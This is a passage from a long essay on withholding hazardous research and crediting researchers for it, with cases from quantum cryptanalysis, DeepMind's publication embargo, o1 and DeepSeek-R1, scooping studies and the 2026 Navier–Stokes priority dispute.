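Gidney concluded that the benefits had been negligible and that "we should just publish openly". He named three problems with announcing research through a zero-knowledge proof.

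One is the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. Quantum computing is such a small field that, in his view, wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. The contest supports his view. But this is an objection to announcing a secret, because a team that kept quiet would not have attracted anyone. Publicity probably mattered less to the first reconstruction, because Schrottenloher was already working on the problem and had helped design the earlier circuit with about 1,100 qubits.

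Gidney also argued that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. He cited George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Aaronson had made a similar prediction in his first post about the result. One of his readers recalled that in 2017 someone announced an attack on a conventional cryptographic algorithm without the details, and another person worked it out within a week. This is also a reason not to announce, but it is harder to avoid because the resource estimates that gave the hint were what Google thought defenders needed. A vaguer warning would have revealed less, but it would have persuaded fewer people to upgrade.

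Gidney's remaining problem is coercion, because criminals and hostile governments can learn from a signed announcement whom to threaten. A team would be safer if it stayed silent, or if it published everything and had nothing left to reveal. An anonymous announcement might also protect the researchers, but they would give up the recognition. Gidney had in mind a world in which quantum computers could already carry out the attack, so the danger was small in March 2026.

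All three problems therefore count against announcing that one is withholding something, but none shows that silence would have failed. Before listing them in his post, Gidney makes a better argument against withholding itself. Quantum circuits for different purposes share the same basic parts, so an improvement to one usually improves others. To protect this secret, the team would also have had to hold back its earlier paper, which was not about codebreaking. The team would then have lost the credit that later researchers now give it for the underlying idea.

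The circuits might still have stayed secret for longer without the announcement. Gidney had them for about ten months before it, and the key technique was in print for the last four of those months, but nobody else published the result until Schrottenloher did, two months after the announcement. One case is not enough to establish that the announcement led to this publication, since Schrottenloher might have found the result that summer anyway.

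But if the team had said nothing, defenders would have kept planning around a figure of 200 million gates when the true number was closer to 60 million. The team could have warned developers privately, but nobody owns Bitcoin, and changing it requires agreement from so many people that a warning to enough of them would not have stayed private.

The announcement had first reminded Aaronson of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who in 1940 calculated how much uranium a bomb would need and did not publish the result. The security experts he most respected rejected the comparison. They told him their field had decades of experience with such decisions and that the right choice was to publish. They said that if publication frightened people who were still using vulnerable systems, the fright might be what those people needed.

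They and Gidney were probably right about these circuits. Open publication in March would have given defenders the same figures with better evidence, and given Gidney credit for the method. It would have meant losing two months of secrecy when no attacker could have used the circuits. That loss would be much more serious for a finding that someone could misuse on the day it appeared.

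## AI laboratories that restrict what their researchers publish

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has held back papers because competitors might use them, whereas the company's quantum team withheld its circuits because thieves might one day use them. The Financial Times reported DeepMind's stricter publication rules on 1 April 2025. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists.

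### DeepMind's publication rules

DeepMind imposed a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered "strategic". Researchers also needed several approvals before they could publish, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*. Some papers never came out, including ones with sensitive details of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and ones that made Gemini look worse than its rivals, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. DeepMind also blocked some papers on flaws in other companies' models to avoid appearing hostile. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* names OpenAI as one of those companies.

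DeepMind had reviewed papers for possible harm before the rules reported in 2025, which mainly protected a product. DeepMind (2022) described a committee of machine learning researchers, ethicists, security experts and others that met every two weeks to evaluate projects and papers.

The company replied that it was still committed to publishing and that its new policies would let its teams keep contributing to the field. *Shifting Tides*, a blog post about the report, adds that DeepMind publishes hundreds of papers a year and thinks an early decision saves researchers wasted effort.

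Google also had good reason to worry about competitors. In 2017 eight researchers published the Transformer, a design for language models that Google had paid to develop. OpenAI built its GPT models on it, and after ChatGPT appeared, Google had to catch up with a company that had used its research for free. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* describes a meeting in February 2023 at which Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told staff to hold off sharing their work and said OpenAI had kept up by reading Google's papers. In *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, Márquez quotes a DeepMind researcher who told the Financial Times in 2025 that it was hard to imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper now.

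Six months is short compared with GCHQ's 24 years of silence, but in AI it is long enough that someone else could easily publish the result first. Schrottenloher matched Google's quantum circuits 63 days after the announcement. One former DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a "career killer".

Most of the scientists who described the rules were anonymous, but Nicholas Carlini, who later reported the FreeBSD flaw for Anthropic, gave his name. He left DeepMind in March 2025, a few weeks before the newspaper's report. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had published only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He argued that security research should be open so that the whole field could learn from it, and did not mention losing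 credit.

Carlini expected more freedom at Anthropic. As far as he could tell, the company published its safety research and kept its work on training and products private. But he admitted he had received special treatment and did not know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. He also called being able to leave a good job over such a dispute a privilege.

### Departures from DeepMind

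Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported figures from Zeki Data, a British company that studies the movement of skilled workers. Zeki used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, excluding managers, executives and interns. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 of these people for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two for every one who left. Of those who had left in the previous 12 months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

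Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline had coincided with the tighter publication rules. ITdaily also reports that the rules were the direct reason some researchers left. But Zeki's figures cannot show how many left for that reason, because public career records do not include people's motives.

The timing does not help much either, because Zeki measured the decline from 2023, two years before the Financial Times story, and Nolan gives no ratio for the months just before and after the story. The ratio would also fall if DeepMind hired fewer people. Some researchers probably decided to leave long before they joined a rival. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes contracts that made some senior staff wait up to a year, on full pay or close to it, before joining a competitor.

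Staff had many other reasons to leave. Those who spoke to Nolan mentioned cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Fortune (2026) reported that a new Gemini model had missed three release deadlines and that staff were fighting management over defence contracts. One research scientist wrote in Transformer, a publication about AI, that they had resigned because Google had signed a deal with the Pentagon.

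Where the researchers went is also evidence against publication rules being the main reason they left. OpenAI keeps its most valuable methods secret too, so it would be an odd choice for someone who left in order to publish. A more informative comparison would be between researchers whose papers DeepMind blocked and teammates whose papers it approved.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out its working at length, in what is called a chain of thought, before answering. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that o1 averaged 74 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, compared with 12 per cent for the earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed the improvement to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. It did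 not explain what it had rewarded or how.

Outsiders tried to work out the rest, with mixed success. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, at first supposed that OpenAI had rewarded each step of the reasoning and that o1 also searched among possible steps while answering. He reconsidered in the Interconnects post *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* and set out the case that all the searching happened during training.

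The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with a paper on the method in January 2025. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The central part of the method is simple:

1. The model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer is known.
2. A program rewards the attempts that reach the right answer and ignores how they got there. It also gives a reward for using the required format.
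3. Training compares each attempt with the rest of the group and makes the better ones more likely.

Suppose the model makes four attempts and only one is correct. Leaving format aside, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one scores about −0.58. Training then pushes the model towards the correct attempt and away from the wrong ones. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, there is no difference to learn from.

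DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero this way, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. Its average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, slightly above the score OpenAI had announced for o1.

DeepSeek's paper came about four months after OpenAI's announcement. The full rediscovery time was longer, since OpenAI must have had its method for a while before announcing the model, but OpenAI has not said how long. Competitors also learned from the announcement that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, which was a useful hint, as Google's resource estimates were.

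In a post on X in late January 2025, Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. The post was generous to a competitor, but it was also a claim that OpenAI had found the ideas first. Chen did not say which ideas he meant, and nobody outside OpenAI could compare the two methods.

That same week, OpenAI told the Financial Times it had proof that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, also spoke of "substantial evidence", but Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details. DeepSeek could have devised its own training method and still copied some of its data.

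DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI, but acknowledged that the underlying model had been trained on the web, which already contained AI-written text. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that he could not be completely sure DeepSeek was right. But he said other laboratories' replication attempts suggested that its method worked well enough without OpenAI's data. OpenAI had also hidden o1's raw chains of thought from users, which made them harder to copy.

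### Who gets cited for reasoning models

OpenAI has kept the credit for showing that a model like o1 was possible. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) credits the company with having "launched this trend". Anyone could give o1 problems and check its answers, so OpenAI did not need a zero-knowledge proof to be believed.

Researchers mostly credit people who published their methods. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that DeepSeek's R1 might have inspired almost all of 2025's reinforcement learning work on language models. By October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) was using DeepSeek's work as its main example of an influential approach. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Lambert and colleagues for the technique's usual name, reinforcement learning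 with verifiable rewards, and credits DeepSeek with demonstrating what it could do. Lambert did not know how OpenAI had trained o1, but he had described a method that others could use.

OpenAI's individual researchers have received less credit for o1 than the company has. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) cites the o1 announcement as the work of "Team OpenAI". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites "Jaech et al.", after the first person listed on o1's system card, a document about the model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. OpenAI's list of credits for o1 names 21 "foundational contributors" to the research and puts Aaron Jaech two grades lower, among the ordinary contributors. The list is alphabetical by first name, which is presumably why he also came first on the system card.

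The DeepSeek paper has nearly 200 authors, so publication did not show who had done what either. But its readers at least see a consistent set of names. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) lists 19 of them in its references, followed by "175 others".

### Unpublished safety research

DeepMind's embargo and OpenAI's silence about o1's training had mainly commercial motives. The reasons for withholding safety findings are harder to determine. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, collected accounts from current and former employees of three companies. Its author was confident that all three kept some safety research internal, but much less sure why.

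Accounts of publishing at OpenAI conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, thought that most of its research on the most serious risks was published, but added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, remembered pushback on several projects that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution. These accounts may all be accurate, since the four worked on different subjects and French-Owen was mostly describing practical safeguards, such as those against hate speech and self-harm.

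One Anthropic employee described a policy of publishing safety research even when this hurt the company commercially, although not all of it was published. Another said researchers were "generally very free to publish things" but had to weigh a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. The essay's author suspected that most of the unpublished work stayed unpublished for harmless reasons, such as lack of time.

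Other reasons are less harmless. A company may want to be known as the only safe one, or to meet future regulations before its competitors can. It may also prefer not to reveal a safety method that it considers too expensive to use. The essay cites interviews with people in the self-driving car industry, who regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Nobody has published comparable interviews from AI laboratories, but the commercial incentive is similar.

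The same finding can give a company several reasons for secrecy at once. Mara, the hypothetical researcher who discovered an inexpensive way to remove a model's safety training, might hear any of these:

| Reason | How it applies to Mara's finding |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Criminals could use the method on models that anyone can download |
| Competition | Rivals could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own models |
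| Reputation | Customers would learn that the company's safety training is easy to remove |
| Lack of time | Her team is busy with the next model and cannot spare two months for a paper |

Mara may not know which reason decided the matter. If several people have to approve a paper, each may object for a different reason, and a manager who is worried about embarrassment may find it easier to talk about hazard. When OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the model's reasoning, but didn't say how much each had mattered.

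Researchers who know why a company blocked a paper may be afraid to tell anyone. In November 2026 DeepMind employees protested against contracts that restrict criticism of the company for life. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Google had already changed the contracts of new staff and said it did not apply the restriction to former employees. The protesters wanted the old contracts changed too. Someone still bound by an old contract would take a risk by saying publicly that the company had blocked a paper to protect its image.

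This makes it hard to claim credit for restraint. If Mara's company would have blocked her paper anyway to protect its product, she gave up nothing by agreeing that it was too dangerous to publish. Her CV would look the same if she had been free to publish and made a real sacrifice by choosing not to. In 1940 Breit could promise to acknowledge the physicists' public spirit because they plainly had nothing to gain by holding back their papers. AI companies often do have something to gain, so a prize for restraint that took their word would also reward ordinary trade secrecy and give them a new reason to describe their secrets as hazards.

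### What researchers receive instead

AI companies pay researchers very well to work under these conditions. Nolan compares salaries at the richest laboratories to those of professional athletes, and writes that shares can make early employees billionaires. Shares are a fairly good substitute for recognition in one respect, because their owner benefits when a secret finding helps the company, even if nobody knows who made the finding. But the companies compete for scarce skills and would have to pay a lot even if everyone published, so high salaries do not show how much extra researchers want for giving up credit.

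Good work can also earn a researcher more computing power. *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) is an interview with Chen, by then OpenAI's chief research officer, who helped rank about 300 internal projects to decide which should get more computing power. The laboratory had about 500 people, so colleagues could judge work that the public never saw, an advantage that researchers lose when they leave.

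Researchers named on a system card or contributor list can more easily use that credit outside the lab. OpenAI listed André Saraiva as a core contributor to o1, and a conference biography from the AI Accelerator Institute describes him as "one of the key contributors" to o1 and its successor o3. LLMpeople, a public directory of AI researchers, links 18 people to the system card on its page *OpenAI o1 System Card* and treats such reports as evidence about their work. OpenAI's list also has separate headings for safety research, safety infrastructure, and internal and external testing, so people whose findings stayed secret can still show that they took part.

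Companies can publish these lists with almost no effort and without revealing their methods. A list can show an employer that a researcher worked on o1's safety, but not whether that person discovered a serious flaw or ran routine tests. Researchers may not be credited on any list for a finding unrelated to a released model.

Little direct evidence shows how employers value unpublished work. Zeki's 2026 figures suggest that AI companies do not much mind a gap in a candidate's publications. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI hired 60 per cent of the people who left DeepMind in a year when its embargo was in force. But many of these people had published before the rules tightened, and Zeki did not separate them from newcomers with no papers. John Jumper, one of the most famous people to leave that year, had already shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's published system for predicting protein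 structures.

Newcomers may depend more on gossip for credit. A former OpenAI researcher told the essay's author that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which may help laboratories near one another. A hiring manager across town may therefore have some idea who was behind a secret result, while a university committee in another country would probably have to rely on the CV.

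## Whether missing credit drives researchers to publish

A researcher whose best result stays in a company's files has an obvious reason to want it published. It is harder to tell whether researchers act on that reason when the result is hazardous, because in most known cases they kept quiet or had no choice.

| Finding | Who withheld it, and why | Rediscovery time | Dated record | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
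| Public-key encryption, 1970 | GCHQ, for state security | About 6 years 5 months | Internal reports | Public recognition from 1997 |
| Doeblin's formula, 1940 | Doeblin, who meant to finish it after the war | About 2 years | Sealed envelope at the French Academy | 2000, 60 years after his death |
| Plutonium, 1941 | Its discoverers, for fear of a German bomb | Nobody published it before its release in 1946 | The journal's record of arrival | Publication in 1946, a Nobel Prize in 1951 |
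| Colossus, 1944 | British government, for state security | About 2 years to ENIAC, a different kind of machine | Official files and Flowers's diary | From the mid-1970s |
| First hydrogen bomb design, 1951 | US government, for state security | Unknown | Classified report | 2001 |
| Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 | IBM, for state security | About 16 years | The published cipher tables | 1994, for the team only |
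| o1's training method, 2024 | OpenAI, mainly for competitive advantage | At least 4 months, if DeepSeek's method is the same | Announcement of the model | At once for the company, little for individuals |
| Quantum circuits, 2025 | Google, because of hazard | About a year | Announcement with a hash and a proof | At once for the resource limits, none for the method |

Most of these rediscovery times are short, but they come from a biased sample. Historians can measure the interval only if someone else found the same thing and the first finder's work later came to light. Suppose an agency holds ten secrets. Outsiders find three of them after 2, 4 and 6 years, and have still not found the other seven after 20. A historian who knows only about the three would report an average of 4 years, although most of the secrets have lasted at least five times as long. If an agency never opens its files,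 its secrets are missing from the sample no matter how quickly outsiders rediscovered them.

The two most recent intervals are hard to compare with the older ones because OpenAI's and Google's announcements gave competitors a hint that Diffie and Hellman never had.

The table also provides little evidence about motive, since it lists only findings that somebody withheld. Researchers who published immediately to get credit would not appear in it.

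### What the second team loses

The temptation to publish depends partly on how much credit a researcher loses by coming second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this in structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it hidden for two to six months, until the paper comes out. If two teams deposit the same structure before either version is released, both have finished the work independently, and the team whose version is released first wins. Hill and Stein found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017. The winners were hard to predict from the teams' experience or prestige, so later differences between winners and losers are mostly due to the outcome of the race.

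The losing papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winning ones, or 44 per cent of the total for both. They were also nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. Researchers who lost received fewer citations for their later work too, 34 per cent fewer for novices and 16 per cent fewer for veterans. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one took 65 per cent of the pair's citations, compared with only 46 per cent for an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one.

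Scientists expect to lose much more than this. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27 per cent, when it was about 3 per cent. They also expected the loser to get 59 per cent fewer citations. People decide whether to publish based on what they expect, so the pressure to publish may be stronger than the actual penalty justifies. Better information could relieve some of that pressure at almost no cost.

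But these losers could still publish, and about 85 per cent did. Mara, the hypothetical researcher whose company keeps her memo secret, gets no citations at all. The figures are therefore a better guide to cases where a hazard review delays a paper by a few months and a rival publishes first.

Competition for credit also changes how scientists work. In a companion paper, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) predicted how many citations each structure would attract from what was known about the protein beforehand. Teams finished the most promising structures more than two months faster than the least promising, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The pattern was weaker among publicly funded groups whose job was to map a wide variety of proteins, and who published only about 20 per cent of their structures in journals. This suggests that the difficulty of the most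 promising proteins does not alone explain the lower quality. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment across several sciences, randomly varying how much competition researchers believed they faced. Those who expected more competition worked faster and ran fewer quality checks.

None of these scientists had to consider whether publishing could cause harm. Someone who skips a quality check to be first may well be impatient with a reviewer who wants three months to think about misuse, but nobody has tested that.

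### Pay in place of publication

The economist Scott Stern tried to find out how much pay scientists give up for permission to publish. For each postdoctoral biologist he studied, he compared job offers from several employers. Comparing different people would have been misleading, because the best researchers can often get both high pay and freedom to publish. According to Sauermann and Roach's *The Price of Silence*, Stern found that firms that restrict publishing offer higher wages.

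An average like this can hide large differences between people. Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach therefore asked doctoral students about hypothetical industry jobs that differed in whether they allowed publication. They began with 1,400 life scientists and later reported on more than 1,900 students across science and engineering. The median student wanted 18 per cent more pay to take a job that didn't allow publishing, according to Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015), but 24 per cent of the students put no value on publishing. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) found that more than a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give up publishing for no extra pay, while some other students would hardly do so for any salary.

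These prices reflect more than the value of credit. Students asked for more if they wanted recognition from their peers, but also if they wanted to contribute to society. *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2011), an earlier version of the study, added a third motive, the hope of moving to a better-paid job. A bonus can compensate researchers who publish to get a better job, but not those who publish because they think the public ought to have the result.

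Students who thought they were especially able also wanted more money to give up publishing. An employer can save money by hiring people who don't mind secrecy, but may end up with weaker researchers. AI companies compete for the strongest researchers, so they probably employ many people who dislike secrecy.

Publications matter to careers in AI too. SiliconANGLE (2016) reported that Apple began publishing AI research in 2016 to help it recruit. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, called intellectual impact "the currency of the career as a scientist". Wu (2024) studied the job market for computer science PhDs, where conference papers give outside employers public information about a researcher's ability. About 24 per cent of industry papers came with a patent application, which the current employer could keep private for 18 months, so during that time it knew something about the researcher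 that rival employers did not.

The effects may differ in size in AI, though. A protein has one correct structure, so the second paper about it adds little, whereas two AI teams with the same idea usually produce somewhat different methods that others can compare. That would make the penalty for publishing second smaller in AI. But AI moves faster, and a six-month delay may leave a method out of date. The surveys also predate today's AI salaries, and an extra 18 per cent is small compared with what the richest companies now offer. The departures from DeepMind are consistent with a strong wish to publish, but nobody has measured how many people left for that reason.

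### Decades of silence

Missing credit does not usually seem to be enough to make people publish. GCHQ's inventors, IBM's cipher team and Garwin all kept quiet about their discoveries for decades.

Perhaps these people had never cared much about credit. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that doctoral students who preferred industry had a weaker "taste for science" than those who preferred universities, and cared more about salary and access to resources. This kind of self-selection can have a large effect. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) put the pay gap between industrial and academic scientists at 28 per cent, but at 13 per cent after allowing for self-selection and other differences between the two groups. These differences therefore accounted for more than half of the gap.

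Self-selection does not explain the silence in these cases well. If it did, people who had not chosen secret work should have been worse at keeping quiet, but Flowers, who was brought to codebreaking by the war, kept the secret for about thirty years. Cocks had only just joined GCHQ when he made his discovery, and Williamson stayed silent even though he wanted to go public.

The law is probably a better explanation. British and American officials could prosecute people who revealed state secrets, and scientists who leaked a discovery could not claim credit for it without identifying themselves as the source. The weapons laboratories also gave their staff some recognition through classified reports and conferences. The long silence therefore shows that the threat of punishment and a restricted audience can keep people quiet, but not that they were indifferent to credit.

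The American fission physicists are stronger counter-evidence because no law stopped them from publishing in 1940. Turner and Anderson still held back work that could have established their reputations. But the physicists expected a war, and the organisers had made an effort to protect their credit.

An AI researcher today is in a different position from either group. A company can fire or sue someone who publishes without permission, but it cannot normally have them imprisoned, and a rival will often hire them.

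### Other reasons for publishing

Credit seems to matter most when a rival is close. Williamson wanted to go public after Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent, though he may have been more worried about the patent than about his reputation. Fear of losing priority probably made it easier for Joliot to refuse Szilard's pact. Junior researchers also need papers to get their next job, and Hill and Stein found that losing a race harms them more than senior researchers.

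People who published, or wanted to, usually gave reasons other than credit. The Brown students who replicated GPT-2 thought withholding it was futile, Carlini believed security research should be open, and the French physicists thought a bomb was many years away.

Publishing also brought credit, which is a reason not to take all of this at face value. A researcher can sincerely believe in openness and find the belief easier to hold because it helps their career. Gidney's case for openness is more convincing than most, because one more paper would probably have made little difference to his prospects, and he agreed to withhold the circuits when others objected.

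There is fairly good evidence that credit affects when and how carefully researchers publish, but much weaker evidence that it makes them release something they believe to be dangerous. In the known cases, the researchers usually also thought that the danger was remote or that someone else would publish anyway. Wanting credit may have made them more inclined to believe this, but that is difficult to detect from what they say afterwards.

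### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A $1 million Millennium Prize Problem asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite. On 15 August 2026 Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved, with the help of AI, that a flow governed by the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They did not publish immediately because they wanted to make the AI's proof readable.

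OpenAI gives its side in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that two of the Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. In roughly 50 hours, about 100 AI agents proved that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes. On 5 September, 88 hours after the start, about 10,000 agents had proved blowup with a smooth force, which settles the prize problem.

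Buckmaster posted his and Alpöge's work at 11:58 p.m. on 7 September, according to Scientific American, and OpenAI announced its own proof 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* sets out what they disagree about:

- **The method:** Buckmaster was suspicious because hardly anyone else was using a smooth force, an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. OpenAI replied that it had given its agents every version of the problem, with and without a force, and that its proofs differed significantly from the pair's.
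- **The drafts:** Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and said he got no answer when he asked whether the model had trained on them. OpenAI said that neither its staff nor its agents had seen the work before its release.
- **The authorship:** Buckmaster said that OpenAI had made two offers, both of which would have cut out Alpöge, who works for a competitor. OpenAI said it had offered a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its mathematics research, called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

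OpenAI first wrote that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later, in a statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine (2026), the company said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system. Buckmaster has said that he does not know whether OpenAI used his data and that he is not accusing anyone.

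The two sides had no shared record of the unpublished work. They disagree about whether OpenAI's work was independent, and a dated document cannot establish who influenced whom. A hash published on 15 August would have proved only that the pair had their Euler result by then, and OpenAI accepts their priority on that result. Buckmaster has asked for an independent investigation, which would need OpenAI's prompts, logs and training records.

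Both sides agree that OpenAI began after hearing a rumour. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that "we were curious if ours could do it too". Buckmaster and Alpöge released their papers before they were happy with the writing, and Buckmaster apologised, blaming outside pressure. Rivalry therefore changed the date and quality of the publication. The result was not hazardous, so the episode cannot show whether the pair would have ignored a danger to avoid losing credit. They kept working after OpenAI's announcement, and on 20 November they posted a proof of blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that many mathematicians regard this version as the real problem.

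### Faster rediscovery by AI agents

OpenAI's agents reached a closely related Euler result about three weeks after Buckmaster and Alpöge. Separate teams already report the same software flaws within weeks of each other, and entrants in the ECDSA.Fail contest improved on Google's withheld circuits about as quickly. A researcher who expects a hazard review to take three months may reasonably fear that someone else's agents will find the same result before the review ends.

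This speed is still expensive. OpenAI said that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, so for the hardest problems the threat comes from a few rich companies. They need a reason to choose one problem over another, and a rumour can give them one. The mathematician Terence Tao warned, in a post quoted by Live Science, that researchers may now have an incentive to stop sharing promising directions. Faster rediscovery could therefore make researchers more secretive about work in progress and more likely to rush to publish once they have a result.

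Some mathematicians already seem to be hurrying. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that a mathematician who had worked alone on the Riemann hypothesis for nearly 12 years rushed out an unfinished manuscript at almost the same time as Alpöge announced a proof. It also draws on *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), which surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs. More than half of those who used AI in their research disliked doing so, yet more than 60 per cent paid for it themselves. DeepTech attributes this mainly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish.

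The pressure to publish might ease if AI made discoveries so easy that being first no longer impressed anyone. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect mathematics to move away from an "ownership culture" based on priority and publication records. They want departments to judge candidates more on talks, discussion and oral examinations. A researcher with a withheld finding would then have less to lose. But employers would first have to change how they judge candidates, which won't happen in time for a student applying for jobs this winter.

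Faster rediscovery also weakens the safety argument for secrecy, because hiding a discovery does less good if others will find it in three weeks. If researchers start to publish more hazardous work as agents improve, they may be afraid of losing credit, or they may have correctly concluded that secrecy no longer achieves much.

### How to separate the motives

A survey experiment could separate these motives better than the historical cases do. Researchers would read about a hazardous finding and choose whether to publish it or withhold it. The survey would randomly vary how severe the hazard was, how close a rival was, and whether defenders needed the information. Some respondents could also choose to publish anonymously or to withhold the finding in return for a guaranteed promotion.

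Someone who mainly wanted career credit would accept the promotion but would not want to publish anonymously. Someone who believed in openness would want to publish, even anonymously, and would not be satisfied by the promotion. Someone who wanted to help defenders would accept secrecy if the defenders received the details privately, and someone who doubted the hazard would change their mind if there were stronger evidence of it.

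People may choose differently in a survey than they would with their own work, so AI companies would also need to record real decisions. For each finding that went to hazard review, a company could note what the researcher asked for before hearing the verdict, how senior they were, and whether they changed their request after a rival published. If junior researchers pushed harder for release than senior ones with equally hazardous findings, that would suggest career credit mattered. A company could test this more directly by offering credit for withheld work to some randomly chosen teams before others and comparing how often each group agreed to hold a finding back.

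## Ways to credit AI researchers for withheld findings

A company needs a way to credit researchers for withheld findings before it can test whether credit makes them more willing to withhold hazardous work. The scheme has to give employers the evidence they would normally get from a published paper. It also has to address whether there was a good reason to withhold the result, a question that publication doesn't raise.

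Such a scheme has to certify five things:

1. who made the finding
2. when they made it
3. that it is correct
4. that it matters
5. that withholding it was justified

A system for crediting withheld findings must establish when a finding was made, who made it, and whether withholding it was justified, without leaking the finding. A record made at the time can usually settle the date, and also the names if everyone involved signs it before any dispute arises. Justification is the hardest to certify because experts disagree about what counts as a hazard. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, told a National Academies workshop that his field needed "more formal norms" for deciding what is a significant information hazard.

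Mara, the hypothetical researcher who found an inexpensive way to remove a language model's safety training, can show how the options differ. Suppose this time no university group finds her method, her company withholds it for two years, and she applies for a university post near the end of that period.

| Option | Who and when | Correct and important | Justified | Use in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
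| Time-stamped repository | Yes | Not until release | The finder's own reasons | Proposed, though Anthropic's ledger of hashes is similar |
| Closed review by outsiders | Only if they see dated records | Yes | Yes, if they consider it | Used for software flaws |
| Attestation to an employer | Whatever the signer has checked | Whatever the signer has checked | Whatever the signer has checked | No well-known example |
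| Internal award or pay | Inside the company | Inside the company | No | Pay is in use |
| Prize for restraint | Yes | Depends on the judges | Depends on the judges | Proposed |
| Publication after a review date | Yes, after release | Yes, after release | Readers can judge later | Used for software flaws |
| Partial publication | Yes | In part | Readers can argue about it | Used |

### A private repository

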